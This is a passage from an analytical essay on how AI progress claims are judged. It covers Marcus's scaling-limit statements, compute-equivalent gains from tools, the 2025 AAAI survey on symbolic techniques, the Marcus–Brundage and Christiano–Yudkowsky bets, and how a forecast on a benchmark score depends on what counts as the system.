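Whether this refutes Marcus depends on which of his statements one tests. In 2022 he wrote about possible scaling limits "in deep learning". Training with a verifier is a form of deep learning, so its gains count against that statement. In 2025 he said he had meant scaling "as it was then defined", that is, more computation and more data in the first stage of training. The later gains don't refute this narrower claim, which is a fair reading of the 2022 essay because the essay discussed scaling laws of that kind. But a limit on one stage of training is a much less alarming prediction than a wall for deep learning, since developers can respond by expanding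 other stages.

### How forecasters count gains from tools

Some forecasters had already accounted for workarounds in their calculations. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues expressed the improvement from a workaround as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the workaround.

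An OpenAI experiment from 2021 shows how the measure works. A model with 6 billion connections wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second network picked the one that looked best. The chosen answers were right slightly more often than those of a model with 175 billion connections that answered once. OpenAI had first trained both models on the same amount of text, so the cost of that training was roughly proportional to their size. The gain was therefore about

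175 / 6 ≈ 29

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold one.

The measure leaves out the computation used to answer. A hundred attempts by the small model take about 3.4 times as much computation as one attempt by the large model, not counting what the second network uses to score them. The measure also assumes that more training would eventually produce the same result. No amount of training on old text would give a model this morning's news, so the gain from web search on that task has no finite value.

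In this experiment, the component that picked the answers was itself a neural network. A workaround can therefore improve results a great deal without containing any rules about the task, so gains from workarounds are not necessarily evidence for hybrids.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called these gains "unhobbling" in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and compared a model without tools to a person who is not allowed to use a calculator or computer. The word implies that the network already has the ability and that something is holding it back. Marcus attributes the same gains to symbols, which he says supply an ability the network lacks.

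The logic circuits described earlier partly support both Aschenbrenner and Marcus. Opus 4.8 could work out the right procedure, which fits Aschenbrenner's picture, but it could not carry out thousands of steps reliably, which fits Marcus's. Both expected tools to help, so scores with tools cannot show who is right. Scores without tools are more informative. Aschenbrenner also expected the networks themselves to keep improving, and so far they have.

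### What AI researchers answered

Participants in this debate often cite the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Scientific American reported as a verdict on whether neural networks alone would be enough. The association's own report, *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), describes a different question, which asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning. The answers were:

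| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% |
| At least 50% | 61.8% |
| At least 75% (part of the previous group) | 24.8% |

The survey had 475 respondents, but only slightly more than 55% of them, about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning. About 160 of these put the minimum at half or more. Researchers with a particular interest in reasoning were probably more likely to answer, since 79% of those who did said the topic was relevant to their own work.

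It is also unclear what "half" would mean, because Claude Code is mostly symbolic if one counts the lines of code that people wrote but almost entirely neural if one counts arithmetic operations. And only 23.7% of the respondents held the strict view that a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning.

In answer to a separate question, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun, who had said scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. But chatbots that could search the web and run Python were already a current approach in early 2025. Someone who thought even those would fall short would have given the same answer as someone who thought adding Python was the solution. Neither question was about whether progress would stall, because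 AI could improve for decades without becoming AGI.

### Two bets and their terms

A bet should be clearer than a survey, because both sides must agree in advance on what counts as winning. In December 2024 Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

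The terms rule out some shortcuts but don't ban tools in general. The system may not read reviews of the film, for example, and in a programming task it may not just combine existing libraries. However, it could look up every case in a legal database before citing it, and a system translating a proof for a checker would presumably use the checker.

The bet is therefore about AI systems and cannot show what deep learning does alone. If Brundage wins with systems that rely on databases and Lean, Marcus could still credit the win to hybrids. A win for Marcus would not show that progress had stalled, because Brundage can miss only two tasks and so needs AI to do at least one of these three: write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, or make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

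The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded an earlier disagreement in February 2022 about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. For the conditions, they cited the time limits "etc." of the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest that researchers had proposed in 2019.

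Under the rules of that contest, the AI receives each problem as a Lean statement and must return a proof that Lean can check. It may not use the internet, and its developers must release it as open source before the olympiad. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems that reached gold standard in 2025 read and wrote ordinary language, and neither was open source. They met the time limit but not the full rules, so the outcome depends on how much "etc." covers. The natural reading is that Yudkowsky came out ahead, since both men were interested in whether AI could do the mathematics. Lean was the obvious way to grade that in 2022, but by 2025 requiring it would have excluded the networks that had managed without it.

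### One question with three boundaries

The remedy is to state what counts as part of the system. Suppose a forecaster had asked in August 2026 whether Anthropic's next Fable model would score at least 62% on Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5.1 appeared in September, and the question could resolve in three ways.

| What counts as the system | Result for Fable 5.1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model with search, code and its scaffold | 65.0% | Yes |
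| The finished network and its written reasoning, with no tools | 60.9% | No |
| A network that also had no help from verifiers in training | No such version is available | Nobody can say |

The first boundary is the right one for judging what customers can do with the product. The second is the closest practical test of whether networks are still improving. The third comes nearest to "deep learning alone" in the sense that Marcus's 2025 essay requires, but only Anthropic could run that test.

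Even in the second version, the forecaster would have to specify whether the model may make several attempts in parallel and how to count the questions it refuses. Either rule could change the answer, because the score without tools is only 1.1 points below the threshold.
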